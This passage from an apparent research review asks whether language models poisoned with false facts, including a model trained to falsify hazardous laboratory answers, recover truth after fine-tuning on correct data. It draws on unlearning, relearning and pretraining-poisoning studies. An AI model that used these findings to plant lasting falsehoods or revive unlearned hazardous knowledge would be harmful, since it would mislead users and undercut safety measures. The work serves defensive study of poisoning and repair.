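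One arm of the experiment should train the poisoned model on unrelated data for the same number of steps. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) used a similar control in four cases where a defence lowered one risk in a language model but raised another, training the original model on school mathematics problems for a matched amount. In two cases, the mathematics lowered the risk that the defence had raised. In the other two, it raised that risk by 10.1% and 19.9%, compared with 35.7% and 56.3% for the defences, so roughly a third of the increase might have come from almost any further training. If mathematics problems lowered the poisoned model's fatal-flaw rate as much as laboratory protocols did, the protocols' content would explain little of the improvement.

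Varying how close the correct data are to the poisoned examples also helps show whether a model needs corrections to those particular examples. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) did this with a model that had begun to misbehave more generally after training on harmful medical answers. A short period of training on corrected answers reduced the misbehaviour more than generic training of the same length, so extra training alone could not explain the benefit. Corrected answers to other medical questions worked about as well as corrected answers to the poisoned ones, which suggests that the model did not need those particular corrections.

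Another arm should use false data that match the correct data in subject, style and length. If laboratory protocols with planted errors reduced fatal flaws as much as correct protocols did, the truth of the data could not explain the reduction. Russinovich's 80 false answers are not a suitable control for the protocol experiment, because they concern the hazardous subjects themselves and differ from the protocols in number and style.

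A test on harmless facts should also include correction, to check that the scoring can detect a recovery when one is likely. If the correct-element share stayed flat even after correction, a flat result after training on other correct data would be very weak evidence against repair.

Every cell needs both the fatal-flaw rate and the correct-element share, and averages should come with results for each subject. For example, in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026), one repair method changed an image classifier's overall accuracy by only 0.01 points, while accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 1.47 points. Each cell also needs several runs, because results from single control runs can vary widely. Two starting models and four kinds of further training give eight trained cells, so running each three times would take 24 fine-tuning runs at every dose.

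## Why would fine-tuning change the form of an error without correcting it?

In Russinovich's test, fine-tuning on correct protocols seems to have replaced wrong values with hedges and omissions in answers to hazardous questions. In answers to harmless laboratory questions, wrong numbers replaced correct ones. At least three mechanisms could produce changes like these. A model that doesn't know an answer may fall back on the style of its new training answers. Learning new facts may damage old ones. Or training may weaken the false answer without strengthening the true one. The three can operate together, but their effects should differ depending on the kind of correct data used.

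### Falling back on the style of the training answers

The idea of a fallback comes from *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions the way unfamiliar questions were answered in its fine-tuning data.

SFT lowers a model's average loss, where the loss on each example is −ln *p* and *p* is the probability the model gave to the target answer. A model that already associates a question with its answer can use that association to lower the loss, but a model without it can still lower the loss by learning which answers are common.

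Suppose 100 training questions ask for the oven temperatures of obscure breads. The answer is 200°C in 60 cases, 220°C in 30 and "a hot oven" in 10. A model that can't tell the breads apart has to give the same probabilities every time, so its average loss is:

*−(0.6 ln p₂₀₀ + 0.3 ln p₂₂₀ + 0.1 ln p_hot)*

This is smallest when the three probabilities equal the answers' frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model will then give a specific temperature for 90% of new obscure breads, with no information about whether it is right. If all 100 training answers had been "a hot oven", it would give that vague answer every time.

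Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. They trained one copy on answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and another on data in which the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both copies favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions moved toward equal probabilities for all four letters, and the second copy's moved toward half B and half C.

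The same pattern appeared with trivia questions. As questions became less familiar, a copy of the model trained on true answers gave more wrong answers, while a copy trained to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" gave that response more often. A third copy was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to questions at random, and how often it gave that response did not depend on familiarity. So it matters which questions are paired with "I don't know" in training, as well as how many are.

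Their experiment on longer answers had a result similar to the poisoned model's. They trained a model to write film and book plots using reinforcement learning, with a reward model built to give unfamiliar claims low scores. Of the facts this model stated, 80% were true, compared with 54% for a model trained with a standard reward model. But the two models stated about the same number of true facts, and the improvement came from leaving out false ones.

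Later work on short, specific answers supports the idea that models copy the style of their training data. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on facts it had not known. The original model declined to answer 3,189 of 21,036 questions. After training on one new fact it declined 758, and after ten it declined none. With ten facts, it also gave about half as many different answers, and it answered with the French town of Alençon 9,393 times.

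However, after training on ten facts, the model could no longer answer 409 questions that it had always got right, and only 4% of these losses involved an answer from the training set. That figure rose to more than 20% after training on 500 facts. Fallback seems to predict the form of the errors better than their content, at least for facts the model once recalled reliably.

The form can also change while the model keeps its internal information about which questions it can answer. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned the same Llama model on questions with specific answers, and it began to make up answers to unanswerable questions. But simple classifiers could still tell answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's activations, even when fitted to the model before fine-tuning. About 60 steps of training on admitting uncertainty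 restored much of the lost behaviour.

Fallback is most plausible in a poisoned model when the false facts are not firmly memorised. Russinovich's model rarely repeated the planted values, so it may well have been guessing, and its guesses could easily take on a new style. Fallback is less plausible in a model that has seen a thousand statements that the capital of France is Berlin, because that model is not guessing when it answers "Berlin". Kang and colleagues say their account covers only entirely unfamiliar questions, and they leave open what happens when a question is partly familiar.

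The hedges are also hard to explain by fallback. Laboratory protocols usually give exact times and quantities, so training on them should make a model's answers more specific. Fallback would produce hedges only if the training protocols were often vague or incomplete on the points the model didn't know. Counting the exact values in those protocols would be an easy way to check.

### Forgetting facts the model already held

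Fine-tuning on true facts can damage other true facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted questions by how reliably Google's PaLM 2-S model could answer them, and then varied the share of unknown facts in its fine-tuning data. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and its accuracy on test questions fell as it did so. A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

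*accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U*

Here *K* and *U* are the known and unknown examples the model had learned, as fractions of the training set. Learning a set of only unknown facts would therefore lower the score by about eight points.

Accuracy fell much more on the facts that the model had known best. When the model trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on well-known facts was 95.6% if training stopped at the best point, but 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. When it trained on well-known facts instead, its accuracy on them was 98.4% after 50 passes. Gekhman and colleagues therefore recommend stopping training early or filtering out the unknown facts.

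*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts held out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the unknown facts were removed from the training data, accuracy ended at 96%. So the drop came from learning unknown facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

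Interference between facts grows steadily with their similarity. The study trained models on 10,000 invented places whose names ranged from random codes to mixtures of real city names. Accuracy on real places fell by 2.1 points with the random codes, and by 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 as the names became more city-like. With a million invented places, accuracy fell by 39 points with the city-like names and by at most four with the random codes.

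A simplified model of memory explains why. It treats each fact as a link between the internal representation of a subject and an answer. One training step on a new fact changes the score of any answer *y* for an old subject by roughly:

*change in score = η × push toward y × overlap*

The learning rate is *η*, and the overlap is the similarity between the representations of the new and old subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan toward Greece. This interference replaces a correct answer with a specific wrong one, as seems to have happened on the harmless laboratory questions. We would not expect it, by itself, to produce hedges.

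Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the mix of facts in the fine-tuning data matters too. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, and taught a model about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions that asked about one attribute, such as university, only for people it did not know. Its accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by more than half, while accuracy on the other attributes fell much less. Even a few unknown facts did serious harm if the training data contained no known facts of the same type.

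The damage depended more on similar wording than on similar meaning. Performance fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words. The Bergadena result, which was attributed to "semantic overlap", does not necessarily conflict with this, because the city-like names were built from pieces of real ones and so shared wording as well.

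Some of this apparent forgetting is probably a failure to retrieve facts that the model still stores. Dang and colleagues found that after their model learned new facts, it attended less to the person's name and relied more on the surrounding words. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) had already shown mathematically how this shift can prevent a one-layer model from retrieving a fact it stores.

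Suppose someone asks for the occupation of an obscure botanist. In a simplified version of that model, the name supports "botanist" with a strength of 3, and the word "occupation" supports "actor", a common answer, with a strength of 2. If the model divides its attention equally between the name and the word "occupation", "botanist" wins by 1.5 to 1.0. If attention to the name falls to 30%, "actor" wins by 1.4 to 0.9, although the model still stores the fact as strongly as before. For a famous botanist, whose name supports "botanist" with a strength of 8, the correct answer would still win by 2.4 to 1.4.

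Ghosal and colleagues also tested this in a full-size model. They made two training sets with the same three answers (USA, soccer and actor), one about famous subjects and one about obscure ones. Every answer in both sets was true. On questions with other answers, the model trained on famous subjects scored 44.5%, and the one trained on obscure subjects scored 37.4%.

It is less clear that the damage starts in attention. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole model. Training only the attention layers caused almost none, but the model learned only 1% of the new facts, so there was little to interfere with the old ones. Changes in the feed-forward layers can alter what later attention layers respond to, so both accounts may describe parts of the same process.

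Self-distillation, one proposed remedy, penalises a model for moving away from an earlier copy's answers. It cut the 15-point drop to about two points while the model still learned the new facts. But if the earlier copy is poisoned, the penalty would tend to preserve its false answers. LoRA did not solve the problem, so the small adapter in Russinovich's test does not rule out forgetting.

Dang and colleagues' remedy, KnownPatch, looks more promising. It puts known facts, 5% to 20% of the data, at the end of training. This worked better than mixing the same facts in throughout, and it also helped with types of fact that the patch did not include. If poisoning has hidden true facts in a similar way, familiar correct data might bring some of them back. This experiment doesn't show that it would, because the damage came from new facts rather than from false statements about old ones.

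### Weakening the false answer without strengthening the true one

Training can also make a false value less likely without making the true one more likely. Suppose a poisoned model gives the true value with probability 0.16, a false value with 0.75 and a vague answer with 0.09. (The first number is close to the poisoned model's correct-element share, and the other two are invented.) Each answer has a weight, and its probability is its weight divided by the total. The table shows how these probabilities shift when training changes some of the weights.

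| Change in the weights | Truth | False value | Vague answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| False value cut to a tenth | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Both specific values cut to a tenth | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| False value cut to a third, vague answer raised 6.6 times | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Vague answer cut to a tenth | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.01 |

Lowering the probability of only the false value would make the truth the most likely answer, but benign data don't show which value is false. If the training simply makes specific values less likely, most of the lost probability goes to the vague answer, and the true answer becomes less likely too.

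This simple version doesn't quite fit the direct test, where the correct-element share stayed at about 16% instead of falling. The fourth row fits better, because there the false value loses weight to the vague answer and the true value's weight doesn't change. Averages over many elements could also hide a more complicated pattern. For instance, the model might state a few true values with near certainty, and the training might affect only the less certain ones.

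The example doesn't explain why the probabilities change. Interference from new facts could weaken a false value just as it weakens a true one. Training on honest answers could also weaken a general tendency to falsify. Poisoning hardly makes answers more ambiguous, so the added ambiguity probably came from the fine-tuning.

### From hedges to confident wrong values

All three mechanisms can also work in the other direction when the training answers are specific. Under fallback, a model that used to decline a question now guesses in the style it has learned. Interference pushes the model toward particular values from the new data. In the last row of the table, training suppresses the vague answer, and more than four-fifths of the freed probability goes to the false value because it was already the most likely.

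But a loss of hedging alone can't explain the results on the harmless laboratory questions, because it would not have reduced the number of correct answers. Forgetting better explains the net loss of correct answers, even if the model also replaced some hedges with wrong numbers.

### An experiment that would separate them

Russinovich's test did not separate these explanations, because it did not vary how specific the correct answers were.

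A better test would poison a model on some bread recipes, then fine-tune separate copies of it on three matched sets of correct versions of other recipes. The first set would give exact values that are new to the model. The second would contain the same recipes at the same length, but with true, vague wording such as "a hot oven" in place of "230°C". The third would give exact values the model already knows. Comparing the first two sets would isolate the effect of specificity, and comparing the first and third would isolate the effect of familiarity.

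| Main mechanism | New exact values | Same recipes, vague wording | Known exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | Fewer hedges, more wrong values | More hedges | Little change in hedging |
| Forgetting | Control loses correct answers | Control loses few | Control loses few |
| Weaker false values | False values lose ground to true ones | Same | Same |

The last row requires a second measurement, because vague answers can hide a change in the relative probabilities of the true and false values. The researchers should repeat each question and require a number in the answer. In the three-way example, the poisoned model would then give the true value 18% of the time (0.16 out of 0.91). Training that reduced the probabilities of both values by the same proportion would leave this at 18%, but training that mainly reduced the probability of the false value, as in the fourth row of the table,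 would raise it to 39%.

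## Is the true answer still in the model after poisoning?

The true answer is often still in the model, at least when the model learned the fact in pretraining. The best evidence comes from tests of unlearning methods, which lower a model's accuracy on chosen facts. Researchers then train the model on something else and check whether the facts return. They often do, sometimes even after the model has been trained on definite falsehoods. This recovery makes it harder to explain why Russinovich's poisoned model recovered nothing from correct laboratory protocols.

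### Facts that return without reteaching

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether a model still stores facts it no longer answers correctly. They lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on a set of facts unrelated to one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain (1975) and the year Pac-Man came out (1980). They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the set, 628 items, and tested it on the other 157. The 628 items gave no help in answering the other 157, so a large improvement on the 157 had to come from knowledge the model still stored.

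Three methods hid the facts. Gradient difference trains the model to make the target statements less probable, while training it normally on other text. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disturbs the model's internal activations when it processes the target text. Random incorrect answer is the closest to poisoning, because it uses false statements as training data. For example, the model would be trained on statements that Juan Carlos became king in 1978, in 1971 and in 1973.

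Deeb and Roger measured success with a recovery rate:

*recovery rate = accuracy of the altered model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining*

Both accuracies are for the facts left out of the retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% with all three methods. Training on incorrect answers had lowered accuracy less than the other two methods had, and retraining brought it back close to its original level.

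The 88% recovery rate includes lucky guesses, since the questions had four options and random guessing would score about 25%. Suppose the original model scores 75% after retraining and the altered one scores 66%. The recovery rate is then 88%, but after subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing, the altered model has kept 41 points out of 50, or 82%. Most of the knowledge survived by either measure. Retraining still brought back most of the hidden dates even when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that the model's accuracy on knowledge that RMU was supposed to leave intact dropped to 25%.

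The results were different for facts that the model had learned only in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it the birth years of invented people and then hid those years. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on incorrect answers, which means the model got at most 35% of the held-out birth years right. A model that had never seen any of the birth years scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so retraining had recovered almost none of the hidden ones.

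Whether a fact survives doesn't depend only on whether the model learned it in pretraining. In an earlier version of the experiment, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and retraining recovered the information. The result changed once Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates, and they tested only one dataset of this kind. To ensure that the facts survived, they also ran a version in which they trained the birth years into the first half of the model's layers, reaching 98% accuracy, and then hid them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. So facts from fine-tuning can return if the hiding leaves them intact.

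*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) gives another reason to doubt a simple rule. It reports an experiment in which models were trained on new facts and then put through unlearning. Some of the resulting models seemed to have lost the facts when prompted with the wording used in training. With new wording, the facts' log probability in these models was still an average of 2.82 nats (a unit of log probability) higher than in a model that had never learned them, which makes the facts about 17 times as probable.

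### Recovery from unrelated text

Retraining on some of the hidden facts requires a list of them, which someone repairing a poisoned model may not have. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tried general web text instead. They used RMU and a form of gradient ascent called LLMU to make two models lose their knowledge of biology, then trained them on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The table shows the models' accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions.

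| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, LLMU | 69.6% | 11.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 69.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, LLMU | 64.6% | 7.4% | 64.7% |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 64.6% | 9.7% | 59.9% |

The models trained on OpenWebText for 1,000 steps, but in most cases they recovered fully within 100. The dataset surely contains some biology, but 100 steps is very little training for relearning a whole subject.

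Some of this recovery probably came from the models answering questions again rather than regaining facts. The scores after unlearning are far below the 25% expected from guessing because the models often failed to answer at all. When the Llama model treated with LLMU did answer, it was right 57.2% of the time, so the web text may mainly have restored its ability to give an answer. The Llama model treated with RMU was right on only 34.2% of the questions it answered, so answering more often cannot fully explain its return to 69.5%.

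*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a Zephyr model so badly damaged by gradient ascent that its accuracy on general questions was 26.3%. Retraining raised its accuracy on the target facts by 16.5 points, but also raised its general accuracy to 54.5%. The study concludes that retraining had partly repaired a collapsed model rather than restored the targeted knowledge. In most of its other tests, models unlearned with the methods that had seemed to work best regained the most accuracy on the target facts after retraining.

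Other follow-up studies also found that much of the knowledge survives. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) used five methods to reduce accuracy on a set of facts to 0%. After retraining on a tenth of those facts, accuracy on the rest exceeded 60% in the worst case, and retraining on harmless data also restored knowledge in most of the models. Survival is not inevitable, though. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to a newer method. The test recovered fewer held-out facts than it did with an older method, even when both methods started from the same accuracy.

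Training a model on one subject can bring back its knowledge of another. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied why this happens in networks trained on logical clauses, where researchers can see which features encode each clause. Erasure might change the weights so little that almost any further training could restore the clause. Or the erased clause might share features with other clauses, so that training on those rebuilds the shared features. During recovery, the weights consistently moved along the same line as they had during erasure, which random drift would not explain well. If language models behave the same way, unrelated text should help most when it uses the features that were damaged when the true answer was hidden.

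### When training repeats one false answer

Most unlearning methods don't teach the model a definite falsehood, so these results may not carry over to poisoning. The RESTOR experiment by Rezaei and colleagues is closer. To corrupt the model's knowledge of 50 people, they had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages containing false facts about them, with each false fact appearing about 60 times. Most versions of the test also mixed unrelated true facts into the passages, which surprisingly made the poisoning stronger. False facts alone lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 65.8% to 61.5%, while adding 25 unrelated true facts to each passage lowered it to 44.5%.

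Rezaei and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods, none of which used correct facts about the 50 people. Each method trained the model against the false passages and used general web text to preserve its other abilities. The table shows the results for a model whose accuracy had fallen to 45.7%. The last three columns cover only the questions that the original model got right and the poisoned model got wrong.

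| Method | Accuracy afterward | Truth returned | Different wrong answer | Planted answer stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 35.3% | 21% | 66% | 12% |
| KL divergence | 42.0% | 39% | 50% | 11% |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | 63.4% | 73% | 20% | 6% |

The KL method pushes the model's predictions on the false passages away from those of the poisoned model. Like gradient ascent, it produced a new wrong answer more often than the correct one. Gradient ascent also lost 32% of the answers that were still correct after poisoning, and KL lost 26%, compared with 4% for NPO. Across five versions of the poisoning, NPO restored accuracy to between 62.8% and 64.9%, just below the original 65.8%.

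NPO also makes the false text less probable, but it pushes less hard as it succeeds. Let *r* be the false text's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. In the simplest version of the method, the strength of the push, relative to gradient ascent, is:

*push = 2r ÷ (1 + r)*

The push starts at a strength of 1 and falls to 0.18 once the false text is a tenth as probable as before. Gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength, so it may go on to damage nearby knowledge. Rezaei and colleagues don't settle why the methods differ, but this explanation would fit the results.

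Unlearning also worked better when the passages contained only the false facts, without the unrelated true ones. The KL method then reached 57.7% instead of 42.0%, and gradient ascent reached 47.5% instead of 35.3%. With this change, both methods scored above the poisoned model's 45.7%.

So a model can still store the truth after reading a falsehood about 60 times in each of several passes through the data. There are three reasons not to generalise too far from this.

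One possible explanation is that the poisoning had barely changed the model's knowledge of individual facts. In a separate test, Rezaei and colleagues planted false facts about only 25 of the people. Accuracy fell by 17.7 points on those people and by 14.7 points on the 25 people the false passages never mentioned. The model had mostly learned to answer certain kinds of questions wrongly, no matter who they were about. Undoing such a general change could bring back many facts at once.

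Some of the answers are also easy to guess. Facts such as citizenship and language often came back, while causes of death and awards mostly did not. Rezaei and colleagues point out that the original model knew citizenship and language better. But a person's name often suggests their language, so these recoveries are weaker evidence of stored knowledge than the recovery of Deeb and Roger's unrelated dates.

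Recovery depended on the model and the kind of poisoning. With Mistral 7B, poisoning lowered accuracy from 52.0% to 35.0%, and NPO raised it only to 42.5%. In another test, the researchers took Wikipedia passages and replaced common names, such as John, with the names of five of the people. Accuracy on those five fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and none of the three methods raised it above 32.4%. The model may have lost the true facts, or it may have kept them and these methods couldn't recover them.

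### What happens inside a model that prefers the false answer

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) looked for the true answers inside poisoned models. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on passages about 52 well-known facts. Some passages gave the true answer, and others gave one fixed false answer per fact, such as Marseille for the capital of France.

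| Share of false passages | Planted false answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

The share of ambiguous answers, which matched neither the true nor the false version, mostly stayed between 25% and 35%. The poisoning therefore moved answers from true to false without making the models noticeably vaguer.

To see where the preference changed, Churina and colleagues used a "logit lens", which applies the model's final output step to its activations at earlier layers. In a 36-layer model trained only on false passages, the middle layers on average barely preferred either answer, but the last layers strongly preferred the false one. On the question of the fastest land animal, one poisoned model favoured "cheetah" over "tiger" through about three-quarters of its layers, then switched to "tiger". The layer where the preference changed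 varied between facts, and was as early as layer 9 for the one involving the zebra and the okapi.

They then tried activation patching. At a chosen layer, they replaced the poisoned model's activations at the end of the question with those of a clean copy, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. This reversed up to 56.8% of the false preferences and worked best in the later layers. It worked less well when the model preferred the false answer more strongly.

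The experiment shows that the poisoned model's remaining layers can still produce the true answer for about half of the facts, but not that its weights still store those facts. The patched activations come from a model that answers correctly, and by the later layers they may already contain the answer. The remaining layers would then only need to carry it through to the output.

Churina and colleagues describe the poisoning as overwriting facts, but they also suggest that it may mainly corrupt the final choice of an answer. Their results don't settle which is right. Asking the questions in Russian gave fewer planted answers and more ambiguous ones, but the share of correct answers fell in Russian too, so changing the language did not simply recover the correct answers. They did not test whether later training on correct data would recover them.

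### What the falsifying model still knew

Russinovich's poisoned models kept their knowledge of hazardous subjects, as measured by multiple-choice questions. Their scores did not fall below the original models' scores by more than noise, and the largest changes were increases. However, the poisoned models were tested as released, with their refusals intact. Russinovich does not report a multiple-choice score for the state in which the models give false answers.

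A free-text test gives stronger evidence. When testers used prompts to get the released Qwen3-14B to answer hazardous requests, without changing its weights, 18.6% of its answers had a fatal flaw, compared with 20.0% for the original model. So the poisoned weights could still produce answers about as sound as before, and the falsehoods appeared only once the refusals were removed. The unpoisoned model still stated about half of the required elements correctly after the same kind of edit, so removing the refusals does not itself destroy the facts.

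This is only indirect evidence about individual facts, since an answer without a fatal flaw can still omit some of them. But it strongly suggests that poisoning hid most of the knowledge rather than overwriting it. If so, fine-tuning on correct protocols left the share of correct elements flat even though plenty of knowledge was still there to recover.

When the altered model answered each question 64 times, it also gave the right value at least once for 80 of 100 required elements. This may overstate how much correct knowledge remains in the model, because a guess that is right 5% of the time has a 96% chance of being right at least once in 64 tries.

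### Why did the truth return in some tests and not in others?

The main tests of later training differ in several ways at once.

| Test | What displaced the truth | Later training | Form of the questions | Did the truth return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger | Unlearning, or several false answers per fact | Other facts from the same set | Multiple choice | Mostly, for pretrained facts |
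| Doshi and Stickland | Unlearning | General web text | Multiple choice | Almost completely |
| Rezaei and colleagues | One repeated false answer per fact | Training against the false passages, plus web text | Short free answers | Mostly, with NPO |
| Russinovich | False answers, then preference training | Correct laboratory protocols | Long free answers | No |

Deeb and Roger directly compared facts learned in pretraining with facts learned in later training, and the pretraining facts returned more easily. This difference can't explain Russinovich's result, because Qwen3-14B already knew about the hazardous subjects before the poisoning began, so its knowledge should have been among the easier to recover.

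**Multiple choice or free recall.** A multiple-choice question only requires the model to recognize the answer, and a guess is often right. Free recall is harder, but Rezaei and colleagues' model recovered even though it had to produce its answers without options. Those answers were short, whereas Russinovich's model had to give several correct facts in one long procedure. Nobody has tested Russinovich's model on the same questions in both forms after fine-tuning it on correct data.

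The results with new phrasings show that wording can matter even among direct questions. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions requiring several steps of reasoning often recovered more of the hidden knowledge than direct questions. A score that stays flat on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

**One false answer or several.** A model that has learned one false answer might be harder to repair than one trained on several, because a single false answer can become a much stronger competitor to the true one. No study has tested this while keeping everything else the same. The true answers mostly returned in Deeb and Roger's study, which used several false answers per fact, and in Rezaei and colleagues' study, which used one false answer per fact and NPO for the repair. In the second study, more training on the false answer made recovery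 slightly worse. NPO brought accuracy to 62.0% after three passes through the false data and to 58.9% after ten.

Russinovich's model falls somewhere between these cases. It rarely repeated the planted values, but some other false values recurred in its answers. A larger run of the voting test covered 74 questions. The votes gave a clear result for 15 of them, and 10 of those results contained a false critical element.

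**Related or unrelated training data.** In *Erase or Hide?*, knowledge returned after training on related facts and, in most models, after training on harmless data. In Russinovich's model, recovery seems to have required data closer to the hidden facts. Training it on 100 unverified answers that another model had written about the same hazardous subjects raised its correct-element share from 16.3% to 38.0%. Training on the 80 false answers from the earlier control experiment, which were altered versions of these, left the share at 14.8%, so matching the subject and style was not enough.

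It isn't clear whether the 100 answers revealed old knowledge or taught new facts. Russinovich removed near-duplicates of the test questions, but different questions on the same subject can still depend on the same facts. The control suggests that the answers taught at least some new facts. An unpoisoned model given the same training fell from 52.6% to 37.9%, almost exactly the poisoned model's final score, as if the training data had determined both scores. Training on the false answers doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because it would neither teach the right facts nor encourage the model to state the ones it knew. Deeb and Roger's design would distinguish them, because its training and test facts share almost no information.

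Training can correct a fault only if the fault affects the model's predictions on the training data. Unlearning had made some of Doshi and Stickland's models much worse at predicting ordinary text. LLMU raised the Llama model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) from 13.6 to 2,870, so there was a lot for training on web text to correct. Russinovich's poisoning, by contrast, included a penalty that kept the released model's behaviour on harmless requests close to the original's. Training on correct laboratory protocols may therefore have done little to correct its tendency to falsify hazardous answers.

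One of Doshi and Stickland's other models doesn't fit this explanation. RMU had lowered a Zephyr model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 66.3% to 14.6%, while its perplexity on web text rose only from 7.9 to 8.5. Training on web text still brought its accuracy back to 65.7%. Russinovich's model had been through preference training, and its test required writing out whole procedures rather than picking an option. Either difference could explain why its knowledge stayed hidden, but no study has changed one without the other.

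## Do false facts fade with enough training on other correct text?

False facts fade as a model trains on other text, usually quickly at first and then very slowly. In most tests, some of the effect remained when training stopped. The clearest exception is a backdoor that training on about 100,000 clean examples almost removed. Few of these tests measured whether the model gave the true answer again.

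Russinovich's poisoned model was still improving at the larger of the two amounts of correct data, so much more data might have helped further. If false facts reliably faded under replay, meaning further training on correct text that leaves out the poisoned facts, then more training could repair the model, given enough time and computing power.

### Absurd facts last longer than ordinary ones

In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) planted false facts in PaLM-8B, a Google model with eight billion parameters, while fine-tuning it on general instructions. They began with one-word falsehoods from an existing dataset and included each one 100 times in the training. The model could still give the false answer thousands of training steps after the last repetition.

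They then wrote five absurd facts, each a short paragraph. One was that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago. Each fact had at least 200 wordings, so the model could not just memorise one string of words. For comparison, they wrote two other versions of each paragraph with the same keywords. A mundane version used the keywords in sensible sentences, and a jumbled version scrambled the word order. They tested whether the model could predict each keyword from the text before it.

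After the model was trained on 200 wordings of an absurd fact over 5,000 steps, it retained the fact for at least 10,000 more steps without further exposure. Its recall of the mundane and jumbled versions faded much sooner. When training included an absurd fact only ten times, recall fell quickly at first and then levelled off, and the model still recalled some of the keywords after 10,000 steps. Repeating the fact once every 1,200 steps was enough to keep recall perfect.

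It isn't clear why the absurd facts lasted longest. Surprise alone can't explain it, because jumbled text is surprising too. Most poisoned knowledge is less strange than mammals from Uranus, so a false oven temperature for bread, such as 130°C, might fade sooner. But the one-word falsehoods also lasted for thousands of steps.

A comparison of weight changes suggests why other training has little effect on such facts. Sun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the changes caused by an absurd fact and those caused by the fine-tuning task, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles. The result was 0.003, compared with 0.88 for two successive rounds of training on the absurd fact. The fine-tuning therefore did almost nothing to reverse the changes caused by the absurd fact. If this is typical, more of the same training would weaken the fact only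 by accident, which would fit the levelling off.

At two examples per step, 10,000 steps is about 20,000 examples, which matches the larger amount of correct data Russinovich used. But the keyword test measures only whether the model can still complete the false text, not whether it gives the true answer.

Sun and colleagues also found a way to keep the false facts out. Every 500 steps, they compared the weights with their values 500 steps earlier, kept the largest 15% of the changes and reversed the rest:

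*new weights = weights 500 steps ago + the largest 15% of the changes since then*

Recall of the absurd fact fell almost to zero, while performance on the fine-tuning task barely dropped. The method worked whether the fact appeared once every 800 steps or about once every 30.

Discarding the smallest weight changes in the combined update removes the false fact, even though the fact depended on a few of the largest changes it caused. Among the changes caused by the false fact alone, removing the smallest 90% left it intact, and removing the largest 20% erased it. A fact the model rarely sees probably moves some weights less than the main task moves others. Even the fact's largest changes would then fall below the cut in the combined update.

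Sun and colleagues' method is prevention rather than repair, because it trims the updates while the model is still training on the false facts. It also needs the weights from before each block of training, which someone who downloads an already poisoned model doesn't have.

### Falsehoods from pretraining

False facts can also enter during pretraining, before the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether false facts survive that later training. They pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. One of their four attacks used short conversations comparing two things. Fifty of the comparisons were between products. In another fifty, the assistant always got a fact wrong, saying for example that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant.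 The questions contained no trigger phrase.

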